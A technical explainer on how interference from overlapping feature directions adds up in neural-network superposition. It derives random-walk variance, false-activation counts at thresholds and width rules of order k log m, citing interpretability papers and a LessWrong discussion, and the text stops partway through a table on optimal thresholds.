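# How interference adds up when many features are active at once in a neural network

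## Overlapping feature directions and how a layer reads them

Each layer of a neural network represents the input as a list of d numbers, called the activation vector, where d is the layer's width. Researchers who study the internals of trained networks usually describe this vector as a sum of *features* rather than giving each number its own meaning. Features are properties of the input, such as the text being in French or the picture containing a dog, that the network represents as directions in the d-dimensional activation space. When two of these directions are not at right angles, the presence of one feature also adds a small amount along the direction of the other. Interference is the total of these small contributions from all the other features present.

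In symbols, a layer that stores m features has m directions w₁, …, wₘ, each a vector of length 1, and its activation vector on a given input is

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ

where xᵢ is the strength of feature i on that input, and zero if the feature is absent. The number of features with nonzero strength is k. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, whose set-up most of the later theory borrows, point out that the features themselves may be complicated functions of the input; only the step from features to activations is linear. The picture has some support from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". It is still an approximation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, list quantities in language models that vary along curves, and concepts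 that take up several dimensions at once.

To recover feature i from h, we take the inner product wᵢ·h, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. This is the *read* of feature i. A unit in the next layer computes the same kind of weighted sum, so it can pick out a feature in one step. If the directions are mutually orthogonal, wᵢ·wⱼ is zero for every pair of different features, and the read equals xᵢ exactly.

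A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually orthogonal directions, however, and networks seem to need far more. When the number of features m exceeds d, some pairs of feature directions must have a nonzero inner product, or *overlap*. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that, for any small tolerance ε, the number of directions whose pairwise overlaps all stay below ε grows exponentially with d. This result bounds each overlap separately, but a layer receives the sum of all active features, so many small overlaps can add up.

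### Three directions in a plane

The smallest useful case has three features in two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way of storing colour in a plane. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three point 120 degrees apart and every pair overlaps by −1/2. After taking the three reads, the layer applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

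| Active, at strength 1 | Activation vector | Reads (red, green, blue) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| red | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| red and green | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the layer recovers it exactly, because all the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When two equally strong features are active, each reduces the other to half strength. If their strengths differ, the weaker one can be lost. For example, with red at 1 and green at 0.4, the readout for green is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into zero. This simple readout fails even though the plane holds enough information to recover both features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that a point in the plane determines the colour uniquely as long as at most two of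 the three are present.

With three active features, the information needed to recover their strengths is lost. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point. White, with all three features at full strength, lands on the same point as black, and Shi and colleagues observe that no decoder can tell those two apart.

Whether this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three features is independently active on 1% of inputs, about 99% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one, and the layer reads those without error. If each is active on half of all inputs, that share drops to 43%. Superposition relies on sparse inputs, meaning that few of the stored features are active at a time.

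Positive overlaps are harder to remove than negative ones. If the plane holds five directions in a regular pentagon instead of three, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and overlap by +0.31. *Math for AI safety* works through the case where two neighbours are both active at strength 1, and the layer reads each as 1.31. When only one is active, the layer reads its neighbour as 0.31 instead of 0, and a ReLU alone doesn't remove this error because the value is positive.

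### The toy model, and what one read contains

The remedy is to subtract a little before applying the ReLU. That gives the model at the centre of the paper by Elhage and colleagues:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of m feature strengths, and W is a table of numbers with d rows and m columns, one column for each feature direction. Multiplying by W compresses the m strengths into the d-dimensional activation vector h. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, takes all m reads at once. The vector b adds a constant bias to each read, and the ReLU then sets negative values to zero. Elhage and colleagues trained small versions of this model on synthetic inputs in which each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b to bring the output x̂ as close as possible to x, with errors on important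 features counting more.

Written out for a single feature i with unit-length directions, the quantity that enters the ReLU is

xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) + bᵢ

The first term is the signal. The sum over all the other features is the interference, and the last term is the bias. Inactive features have xⱼ = 0 and drop out, so the interference has at most k terms however large m may be. Each is one feature's strength times one overlap, with the sign of the overlap. (Shi and colleagues call the interference cross-talk, and they add a residual for anything in a real activation vector that the features fail to account for. The toy model has no residual.)

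A negative bias acts as a threshold. With a bias of −0.5, the output stays at zero until the read exceeds 0.5. This removes small positive interference but also subtracts 0.5 from every genuine signal, which rescaling the weights corrects. The value 0.5 is a natural choice when active features have strength 1, because it is halfway between the correct reads for an absent feature (0) and a present one (1). Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove guarantees for this same formula with features that are either on or off, and they use a bias very close to −1/2 for evenly spread directions and random inputs.

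Interference can now cause two kinds of error: a false activation, when it raises the read of an absent feature above the threshold, and a missed feature, when it pushes the read of a present feature below it.

### How small the overlaps are

Two directions chosen at random in a space of many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with a typical overlap of 1/√d in d dimensions. If we rotate the space so that the first direction is (1, 0, …, 0), the overlap is the first entry of the second direction. The squares of that direction's d entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and a typical entry has size 1/√d. The overlap is equally likely to be positive or negative.

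Could a careful arrangement do much better than chance? Not when m is far larger than d. The Welch bound states that among any m unit vectors in d dimensions, the largest overlap, ignoring sign, is at least

√((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

The proof uses the matrix of all overlaps, WᵀW. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m, but at most d of them can be nonzero. The squared entries of the matrix must therefore add up to at least m²/d. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries, m(m − 1), we find that the average squared overlap is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). The largest squared overlap is at least the average, so the largest overlap in absolute value is at least the square root of this bound. For three vectors in a plane, that square root is 1/2, which the 120-degree arrangement meets exactly. When m is much greater than d, it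 tends to 1/√d, which is already the typical size of the overlap between random directions.

The width of a layer nearly fixes the typical size of the overlap between two feature directions. Training can shift overlap from one pair of features to another and choose its sign, but it cannot make the average squared overlap much smaller than it would be for random directions. Real models seem to have about this much overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured overlap in the final weight matrix, where each vocabulary item has its own direction, and found that the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the width of the layer. Vocabulary items are a stand-in for features here, and the study did not measure the more abstract features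 of the middle layers.

The running example is a layer with d = 4,096 that stores m = 1,000,000 features along random directions. Active features have strength 1, and the threshold is 0.5. The typical overlap between two features is 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016, and the Welch bound is almost the same. Some pairs overlap more. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) estimates that the largest of K random overlaps with a given direction is about √(2 log K)/√d. For a million features, the largest overlap is therefore roughly 0.08.

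When a single feature is active, its overlaps with other features do no harm, but only because the threshold sets the million resulting reads, each around 0.016, to zero. The squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to about m/d, or 244, against a squared signal of 1. Without the threshold, the layer would therefore pass on far more error than signal across its million outputs. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues find that a version of their model without the ReLU never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

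### From one overlap to the sum

Elhage and colleagues split their model's error into one part for each possible number of active features. They analyse the part for a single active feature, which dominates when inputs are very sparse. They note that when several features are active, interference compounds and begins to affect the active features too, but they leave the explicit expressions to the reader.

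Ivanitskiy and colleagues place 50 features in 25 dimensions so that every pair overlaps by exactly 1/7 in size, then switch on six of them. In the input they plot, the six active features all read above 6/7 and the other 44 do not, so a threshold of 6/7 separates the two groups. Because the 50 directions add up to zero, each feature overlaps positively with 21 of the others and negatively with 28. If an active feature overlaps negatively with the other five active ones, it reads only 2/7. If all six active features overlap positively with an absent one, the absent one reads 6/7. The three cases have the same number of active features and the same size of overlap, and differ only in the signs of the overlaps.

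The interference in the running example also depends on the signs of the overlaps, but on a larger scale. With 100 features active and every overlap at its typical size of 1/64, the interference at an absent feature could be anything from zero, if the signs balance, to 100/64, or about 1.56, if they all agree. The upper end is more than three times the threshold of 0.5, which 32 contributions of the same sign are enough to reach.

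The literature contains four views of how interference grows with the number of active features, k. On the random-walk view, the signs of the overlaps are effectively random, so most contributions cancel and the typical total grows only with the square root of k. On the second view, the overlaps can line up for particular sets of features, and the total then grows in proportion to k. On the third, training arranges the signs by placing features that tend to occur together in definite relations to one another, which makes interference on ordinary inputs systematic and sometimes helpful. On the fourth, the network removes small contributions, through thresholds or active correction, before they build up. The first three views differ on the signs of the overlaps, while the fourth concerns what the network does with the interference.

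## The view that interference adds up like a random walk

On the random-walk view, the 100 contributions in the example above behave like 100 steps, each equally likely to go left or right. Such a walk typically ends about √100 = 10 steps from where it began. Each step is 1/64, so the total interference is about 0.16, compared with 1.56 if all 100 contributions had the same sign.

### The variance of the sum

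Consider a feature i that is absent from the input. Number the active features 1 to k, and write cⱼ for the overlap between feature i and active feature j. The interference at feature i is

I = x₁c₁ + x₂c₂ + … + xₖcₖ

If the directions are random and independent, each overlap has mean zero and mean square 1/d. I then has mean zero as well, so its variance is the average of I². With two active features, the square is

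(x₁c₁ + x₂c₂)² = x₁²c₁² + x₂²c₂² + 2x₁x₂c₁c₂

The squared terms average x₁²/d and x₂²/d. The cross term averages zero, because c₂ is as likely to be positive as negative whatever value c₁ has. With k active features there are k(k − 1)/2 such cross terms, and all of them average zero for the same reason. Only the squares remain:

variance of I = (x₁² + … + xₖ²)/d = k × (mean squared strength)/d

When all active features have strength 1, the variance is k/d and the typical size of the interference is √(k/d). If feature i is active, only the other k − 1 features interfere with it, but this makes little difference when k is large.

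In the unpublished draft *Random Superposition*, Edmonds (2024) treats each overlap as itself a random walk, with d steps of about 1/d each. The interference is then a single walk of k × d steps, and its typical size is √(kd)/d, which is again √(k/d).

For the running example, with d = 4,096, the formula gives these values:

| Active features, k | Typical interference, √(k/d) | Total if every overlap were +1/64 |
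|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 1.0 | 64 |

Typical interference reaches the threshold of 0.5 at 1,024 active features and equals the signal at 4,096, the width of the layer. At any width, typical interference in one read is as large as the signal when k = d. Quadrupling the number of active features doubles the interference, and quadrupling the width halves it.

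The number of stored features, m, doesn't appear in the formula. A layer that stored a billion features along random directions would have the same typical interference of 0.25 when 256 of them were active.

How often interference reaches two or three times its typical size depends on the shape of its distribution as well as its variance. The distribution is close to a Gaussian, or bell curve, by the central limit theorem, because interference is the sum of many independent contributions, none of which dominates. In a wide layer the approximation is good even for small k, because a single overlap is already nearly Gaussian. (The LessWrong post *How much superposition is there* gives the exact result, that the squared overlap of two random unit vectors follows a Beta distribution.) Under the Gaussian approximation, about 68% of absent features read within √(k/d) of zero, and about 95% within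 twice that. With 256 active features in the running example, about 95% of the absent features read between −0.5 and 0.5.

### What the derivation assumes

The directions in a trained network are fixed, so the overlap between "French" and "dog" is not random, and any randomness has to come from the inputs. Suppose each input activates an arbitrary set of k features, chosen without regard to their directions. The contributions to feature i are then a random sample from its list of m − 1 overlaps. If that list averages about zero and k is small compared with m, the variance formula still holds, with the mean square of the list in place of 1/d. Edmonds similarly says that the square-root law applies if the inputs are random, or if the directions are drawn at random after the inputs are fixed. For any fixed set of directions, there are still some inputs on which the contributions agree in sign.

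The choice of active features must also be unrelated to the geometry. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) accordingly restricts the picture of interference as unstructured noise to sparse, weakly correlated features. This assumption is delicate, because there are so many cross terms. If the contributions of any two active features have a correlation of ρ instead of zero, the variance becomes

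(k/d) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

At k = 256, a correlation of 0.004 doubles the variance, and a correlation of 0.01 raises the typical interference from 0.25 to 0.47. A researcher examining one pair of features at a time could easily miss correlations that small. Negative correlations reduce the variance in the same way.

Finally, the active features need comparable strengths. The variance formula allows for unequal strengths, but one strong feature can supply most of the total. With 99 features at strength 1 and one at strength 10, the squared strengths add up to 199, half of the variance comes from the strong feature, and the typical interference in the running example is 0.22 instead of 0.16. The interference at each absent feature then depends heavily on its overlap with the strong feature, and averages over signs much less than it would with k = 100 equally strong features.

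### Trained directions in place of random ones

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, tested how well the random-walk formula describes directions that a network has learned. They trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on an average input, at strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each feature was active or absent independently of the others. To predict the model's error, they treated the interference at each feature as Gaussian noise with mean zero and

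variance = k × (mean squared strength) × (m − d)/(d(m − 1))

The last factor is the Welch value, the smallest mean squared overlap that geometry allows. Using it in place of 1/d, the value for random directions, assumes that training reaches this minimum. For strengths between 0 and 2, the mean squared strength is 4/3, so the noise is about 15% larger than it would be if every active feature had a strength of exactly 1.

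In the running example, the substitution lowers the typical interference by only 0.2%. The substitution matters more in layers that store few features relative to their width. When m is twice d, the variance is about half that of random directions, and when m equals d, it is zero because the directions can all be orthogonal.

Guo and colleagues also checked the assumption that overlaps average zero. The average overlap in their trained models was about −1/(m − 1). This is the lowest possible value because the squared length of the sum of m unit vectors equals m plus all the pairwise overlaps, and it cannot be negative. With a million features and 1,024 of them active, an average that low would shift each read by about −0.001, compared with typical interference of 0.5. A uniform shift would be harmless anyway because the bias can cancel it.

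The predicted error closely followed the error of the trained models across different widths and numbers of active features. In wide layers the prediction was slightly too high, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the finite size of their models. They also note that the Gaussian overestimates how often unusually large interference gets past the ReLU. (In layers that are too narrow for the density of their inputs, training leaves some features out, and the number of features kept takes the place of m.)

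This is good evidence that learned directions can interfere like random ones. But the features in the central experiments were independent by design, so the inputs met the main assumption. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the interference was no longer the same for every feature. Training gave frequent features a larger share of the layer's dimensions, and the variance of the interference at a feature is inversely proportional to its share. A feature with twice the average share has half the variance, so √(k/d) is then an average over features with different amounts of interference.

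### A disputed logarithm

*Some costs of superposition*, a LessWrong post that Linda Linsefors published in March 2024, uses the random-walk argument to estimate how many features can be active at once. Linsefors considers features that are either on or off and takes the noise that one active feature causes in another to be

ε = √(8 ln m / d)

This value comes from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about how many nearly orthogonal directions fit into a space. Linsefors then adds the contributions as a random walk, so that k active features cause noise of ε√k. For the signal to exceed the noise, ε√k must be less than 1, which gives

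k < d/(8 ln m)

In the running example ε is 0.164, and the limit is 37 active features.

A commenter objected that the typical overlap between two random unit vectors is 1/√d, with no logarithm. Removing the factor √(8 ln m) changes the limit to k < d, which raises it from 37 active features to 4,096 in the running example. Linsefors called this a good point and traced the logarithm to the lemma, which bounds the worst overlap in the best possible arrangement of directions. A footnote to the post had already said that this was a worst case, and that the typical overlap was probably of the same order of magnitude. Linsefors now thought that assumption was wrong for large m, and suggested using typical overlaps to add up noise and the worst overlap to count how many features fit.

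The commenter was right about the noise in a single read. The largest overlap grows with the number of features because each new direction adds another chance of an unusually close pair, while the typical overlap stays the same. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for methods that extract features from activations, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Its overlap measure, which tracks each feature's closest neighbours, is about 0.15, whereas the typical overlap at that width is 0.036. The measure falls as one over the square root of the width and depends only logarithmically on the number of features. Using the largest overlap for every step of the random walk wrongly assumes that the 37 features active on an input are those with the largest overlaps, when they are activated at random.

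Edmonds's draft has the same property. It bounds every overlap by √(4 ln m / d), which is 0.116 in the running example, and multiplies by √k. The result is a valid upper bound on the interference, but it is about seven times the typical size.

Another reader of the post tried the formula on 100 features in 100 neurons. The formula gives a limit of 2.7 active features, although 100 orthogonal directions would let all 100 be active without interference. Linsefors agreed that the estimate was almost two orders of magnitude off, because the bound on the overlap is far from the true value of zero. The random-walk formula with 1/d is also wrong here, since it gives noise of 1 when all 100 features are active. The formula of Guo and colleagues is correct in this case because it uses the Welch value, which is zero when m equals d.

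The corrected limit of k < d marks only the point where noise equals signal in a single read, and a layer with a million reads will get some of them wrong at a much smaller k. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that a width of order k log m is enough to recover a given set of active features, so a logarithmic factor returns when every read has to be right.

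### How finely a read can grade a feature

Linsefors also considers features that come in degrees, such as how angry a text sounds. If strengths range from 0 to some maximum a, and the other active features are near that maximum, the noise is proportional to a as well. The number of levels that a read can tell apart is about the maximum divided by the noise, and a cancels. With the corrected overlap, the number of levels is roughly

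√(d/k)

In the running example, this gives 16 levels with 16 active features, 4 levels with 256, and a single level with 4,096. Making all features stronger doesn't help, because the interference grows by the same factor. Linsefors describes the features as becoming "boolean-ish", or closer to yes-or-no properties, as the input becomes denser. Feature strengths can still vary continuously, but the reads are less precise.

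The estimate is generous because it spaces the levels only one typical noise apart. At that spacing, a reading is closest to the wrong level whenever the noise exceeds half a step, which happens about 62% of the time. Reducing that to about 5% requires levels four times as far apart. That leaves room for three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) with 64 active features, and only two (absent and present) with 256. However, the range is set by the maximum strength, while the noise depends on the mean square, so if most active features are well below their maximum, a strong one stands out more clearly than √(d/k) suggests.

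Engineers can store a network's numbers with fewer digits without losing much performance. Linsefors guesses that this may be because interference already limits the precision of the activations. The post gives no evidence for this, and rounding could be harmless for other reasons.

### One noise scale for every read

The variance formula describes the read of one feature, but a layer takes all m reads from the same activation vector. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) work out exactly whether the errors in those reads occur together or separately for a Gaussian dictionary. A dictionary is the full list of feature directions, and in a Gaussian one every entry of every direction is an independent normal random number with variance 1/d. The directions therefore have lengths close to, but not exactly, 1. The k active features are chosen at random,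 each with strength 1.

Let H be the squared length of the activation vector divided by k. H averages 1 and varies little in a wide layer. Taken together, the reads have the following distribution:

- read of an absent feature j = σWⱼ
- read of an active feature i = H + σ(Zᵢ − Z̄)

where σ = √(kH/d), the W's and Z's are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and Z̄ is the average of the k Z's.

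The proof starts by holding the activation vector h fixed. The direction of an absent feature is independent of h, so its inner product with h is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖h‖/√d, where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Since ‖h‖² = kH, this standard deviation is σ. The k active directions add up to h, so their reads add up to ‖h‖² and average exactly H. The deviations from that average must sum to zero, which explains the −Z̄.

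This result holds for any k and d and does not rely on the central limit theorem. When the feature being read is one of the k active ones, the read has mean 1 and variance (k + 1)/d. Interference from the other active features contributes (k − 1)/d of that variance, and the random length of the feature's own direction contributes 2/d. The 2/d term would disappear if the directions had unit length.

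Every read on one input has the same noise scale σ, which the variance formula doesn't show. In the running example, 256 features are active and 999,744 are absent. Given the activation vector h, the reads of the absent features are independent draws from one bell curve, whose width is the length of h divided by √d. A researcher could therefore estimate the noise on an input from that length alone, without knowing which features are active, as long as the directions behave like random ones.

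When the active directions add up to an unusually long vector, the noise increases in every read at once. For a fixed k, this effect is small in a wide layer. With d = 4,096, H typically varies by about 2% and σ by about 1%. Variation in k matters much more, because an input with four times as many active features has twice the noise in all million reads. Errors therefore tend to concentrate on the densest inputs.

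Because the law is exact, Li and colleagues can also simulate layers that are far too large to build. They draw H, the active reads and the few largest absent reads directly from the law, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on m or d. One set of simulations has 1,024 active features out of about a trillion.

Only some of these results are known to hold without a Gaussian dictionary. For units that read two features at once, Li and colleagues prove that the main term in the error rate stays the same when the dictionary's entries are random signs, or follow any of a broad class of other distributions, provided that d is much larger than k. The result for the joint distribution of all the reads relies on special properties of the Gaussian. They leave open whether their results about getting every output right hold for other dictionaries, including learned ones.

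### The same sum in earlier memory models

Researchers working on artificial memories met this problem decades before anyone studied it in the features of language models. A Hopfield network stores patterns of +1 and −1 across d neurons by adding all of them into one table of connection weights. When the network recalls a pattern, each neuron receives its correct value plus a contribution from every other stored pattern. Each contribution is the overlap of two random patterns, about 1/√d in size with a random sign, so P stored patterns produce crosstalk of about √(P/d). Every stored pattern in a Hopfield network interferes all the time, whereas in a layer with superposition only the active features do. McEliece, Posner, Rodemich and Venkatesh analysed the capacity of this memory in 1987, and Li and colleagues cite their work for the finding that the constant in the capacity depends on which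 errors are acceptable.

Vector-symbolic architectures are a closer parallel still. They represent each symbol by a random high-dimensional vector and a set of symbols by the sum of its members' vectors, as in Plate's *Holographic Reduced Representations* (1995). To test whether a symbol belongs to the set, one compares its vector with the sum, which is the same operation as reading a feature. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) describes a central problem of the field as bounding the crosstalk in terms of the vectors' dimension (d), the number of items in the sum (k) and the size of the alphabet (m). It credits Frady and colleagues (2018) with using the central limit theorem to treat the crosstalk as Gaussian, but its own proofs require only that the vectors' overlaps all be small, not that the vectors be random. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*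 (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) connects the two traditions by bounding the dimension needed for such membership tests in four of these architectures and analysing a variant of the Hopfield network on some of the same tasks.

These memories give the random-walk view its clearest support because their designers draw the vectors at random, so the assumptions hold by construction. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) describes a direct test that sums k vectors from a random collection of 1,000, then looks up the k vectors most similar to the sum. According to *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021), a formula based on Gaussian crosstalk predicts the accuracy of recall in such memories very closely. The formula also includes the number of stored vectors, because with more vectors, noise is more likely to make a wrong one look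 like the right answer.

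## When random interference crosses activation thresholds

With 64 features active in the running example, the typical interference at an absent feature is 0.125, a quarter of the 0.5 threshold. An absent feature crosses the threshold only when its interference is positive and at least four times the typical size, which happens about once in 32,000 reads. Errors this rare have little effect on a unit that depends on a single feature, but the layer reads almost a million absent features on every input, so about 32 of them cross the threshold.

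The threshold only has to identify which features are active, which is easier than recovering their strengths. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, point out that when m exceeds d, linear reads can never reproduce every strength exactly, but a threshold on the same reads can identify the active features without error. Whether the threshold succeeds on a given input depends on the most extreme of the million reads.

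### The expected number of false activations

Write θ for the threshold and Q(z) for the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds z. The interference at an absent feature has typical size √(k/d), so its read exceeds θ with probability Q(θ√(d/k)). There are m − k absent features, which gives

expected false activations = (m − k) × Q(θ√(d/k))

Averages add up even when the errors are related, so this formula doesn't assume that the reads are independent. An active feature of strength 1 reads 1 plus the interference from the other k − 1. The layer misses it when that interference falls below −(1 − θ), and so

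expected missed features = k × Q((1 − θ)√(d/(k − 1)))

In the running example θ√(d/k) is 32/√k, and the formulas give these values:

| Active features, k | Threshold divided by typical interference | Expected false activations | Expected missed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.7 | 0.008 | less than 0.001 |
| 64 | 4.0 | 32 | 0.002 |
| 128 | 2.8 | 2,300 | 0.3 |
| 256 | 2.0 | 23,000 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 1.0 | 158,000 | 160 |

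Between 32 and 64 active features, the typical interference grows by 41%, while the number of false activations grows about 4,000-fold. This happens because the tail of the bell curve shrinks roughly as exp(−z²/2), where z²/2 is inversely proportional to the variance of the interference, k/d. Here z²/2 equals 512/k, so doubling k from 32 to 64 lowers it from 16 to 8, which by itself multiplies the tail by e⁸, or about 3,000. The growth slows once z²/2 is small, and false activations increase only tenfold from 128 to 256 active features.

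Bell-curve approximations should be accurate to within several per cent here, even in the far tail, where they often fail first. This is because the reads of absent features in a Gaussian dictionary are exactly Gaussian once the activation vector is fixed.

### Three boundaries

With 37 of a million features active (k = 37), the expected number of false activations per input is 0.07, and about 7% of inputs have at least one. The expected number reaches one at about k = 45, where around 63% of inputs have at least one false activation. At that point, only 0.0045% of the features are active.

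At about k = 71, the running example has as many false activations as true ones. This is the start of its interference-dominated regime, the range of k in which interference causes at least as many errors as there are correct responses. Typical interference is only 0.132 at this point, up from 0.105 when the first error became likely.

The last boundary is k = 4,096, where typical interference in a single read equals the signal. Some writers use "interference-dominated" only for this stricter condition. At this k, about 307,000 absent features read above the threshold, and the layer misses 31% of the active ones.

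Between k = 71 and k = 4,096, the individual reads are still informative. With 256 active features, an active feature has a 98% chance of crossing the threshold and an absent one has a 2% chance. Because absent features outnumber active ones by about 3,900 to one, 99% of the outputs above zero belong to absent features, even though a researcher who tested the layer one feature at a time would find it accurate. In the next layer, a unit that takes input from a few features will usually receive the right values, but one that adds up thousands of outputs will receive mostly errors.

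### Where the logarithm comes from

A simple bound turns the count into a rule for the width. Q(z) is always less than exp(−z²/2), so the expected number of false activations is less than m × exp(−θ²d/(2k)). This bound equals one when

d = 2k ln m / θ²

and for a threshold of 0.5 that becomes

d = 8k ln m

In the running example the rule allows 37 active features. The exact tail allows 45, because the exponential overstates the tail probability about twelvefold at this distance from the mean.

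Solving the rule for k gives k < d/(8 ln m), which is the disputed limit in *Some costs of superposition*. This limit is too strict for the noise in a single read, but it is a good estimate of how many features can be active before some read in the layer crosses a threshold of half the signal. One reader of the post suspected this, writing that its estimate of the overlap "might be the relevant bound for the noise anyway". Both versions of the limit contain an 8 by coincidence. Here it is 2/θ², with θ = 1/2.

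The logarithm measures how far the most extreme of many reads lies from the typical one. Among m Gaussian reads, the largest is about √(2 ln m) times the typical size, or 5.3 times for a million. This ratio grows very slowly with m, so storing a billion features instead of a million would lower the limit only from 37 active features to 25. For a fixed number k of active features, the layer can store exp(d/(8k)) features, so halving k squares the number it can store.

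In a real network, k and m may refer to different sets of features. Every active feature adds noise, even if the next layer never reads it, so all active features count toward k. Errors can occur only in the features that the next layer reads, so only those count toward m. If the next layer read just 1,000 of the million features in the running example, the limit would rise from 37 to 74. Active features that go unread also increase the width required. Li and colleagues prove that when the features being read make up only a quarter of the active ones, the required width is four times what those features would need alone.

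### Guarantees for random and for fixed directions

Vompa proves the k log m rule without the central limit theorem. The directions are random unit vectors, and the strengths can have any distribution between −1 and 1 as long as it is independent of the directions. If

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ every read, of active and absent features alike, is within ε of its correct value.

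The proof bounds the average of exp(λ × overlap) for any number λ. The even moments of an overlap (its average square, fourth power and so on) are no larger than those of a Gaussian with variance 1/d, so this average is at most exp(λ²/(2d)). For a sum of k independent contributions, the averages multiply to at most exp(kλ²/(2d)). By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. With the best choice of λ, this implies that the interference exceeds t in absolute value with probability at most 2exp(−dt²/(2k)). Adding this probability over all m reads gives the condition on d.

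For ε = 0.5, the layer needs a width of at least 8k ln(2m/δ). If it has to be right on 99% of inputs, δ is 0.01, and the running example can have at most 26 active features. This is lower than 37 because the requirement is stricter and limits errors in both directions. The guarantee applies to any set of active features fixed before the directions are drawn. It doesn't cover every set of k features with the same directions. That stronger guarantee takes a width of order k² log m.

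Vompa uses separate terms for absent and active features. The terms differ mainly because far more features are absent than active. At k = 64 in the running example, the term for absent features is about 670 and the term for active ones is 0.04. At a threshold of 0.5, almost all of the risk comes from false activations.

The same analysis allows for noise from sources other than features. The proof splits the tolerance ε between noise and interference. Reserving half for noise cuts the permitted number of active features to a quarter, because the width depends on the square of the tolerance. Vompa observes that this split is pessimistic. Independent errors add in variance, so an input with little noise can tolerate more interference.

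To check the predicted failure rates, Vompa ran 40,000 trials for each combination of k from 2 to 24, d from 64 to 512, m from 512 to 4,096, and tolerances from 0.1 to 0.9. The active features had strength 1 and there was no added noise. The comparison includes only settings with at least 100 failures, so the lowest failure rate it covers is 0.25%. The failure rate predicted from the Gaussian tail converged on the observed rate as success approached 100%. The match was poorer where failures were common because the prediction adds the probabilities of errors that can occur on the same input. These simulations confirm the arithmetic for random directions in small layers, but they don't test whether trained networks have such directions.

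A trained network has one particular set of directions, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a theorem for that situation, with randomness only in the input. Each feature is active independently with probability k/m, at strength 1, so k is now the average number of active features. The bias for each feature is −1/2 minus the average interference that the feature receives at that density. Suppose the unit-length directions are spread evenly, in the sense that the squared reads of any vector add up to m/d times its squared length. Then the layer identifies exactly the active features with probability at least 1 − δ if

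k ≤ d × (1/(8 ln(2m/δ)) − μ/6)

where μ is the largest overlap between any two features. The first term in the brackets is the same limit as before, again with an 8. When μ is much smaller than 1/ln m the second term is unimportant, and the layer can handle a number of active features of order d/log m. Getting each strength right to within a small error η, and not just the identity of the active features, multiplies the first term by η². An error of at most 0.2 therefore costs a factor of at least 25 in k.

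Random directions in the running example don't satisfy the condition. The largest overlap among all pairs of a million features is about 0.11, so μ/6 is 0.018, while the first term is 0.0065 for δ = 0.01. The right-hand side is therefore negative, and the theorem guarantees nothing for any k. An arrangement that met the Welch bound, with every overlap equal to 1/64, would satisfy the condition for 16 active features. Random directions would start to satisfy it only at a width of about 32,000. This is a weakness of the method of proof more than of random directions, since the direct count shows that typical random directions work with more than 40 active features. The proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which allows for any one active feature contributing as much as the largest overlap.

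### Raising the threshold

With a threshold of 0.5, false activations are far more common than missed features. At k = 64, the layer makes 32 false activations for every 0.002 missed features, a ratio of 16,000 to 1. Raising the threshold removes many false activations but adds a few missed features.

If both kinds of error count equally, the best threshold is the point where a small increase would add as many missed features as it removes false activations. The bell curves for absent and active features, each multiplied by the number of features in its group, have the same height there. Solving for that point gives, to a close approximation,

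θ = 1/2 + (k/d) ln((m − k)/k)

| Active features, k | Best threshold | Expected false activations | Expected missed features | Total errors with threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 32 |
| 128 | 0.78 | 5 | 14 | 2,300 |
| 256 | 1.02 | 24 | 135 | 23,000 |

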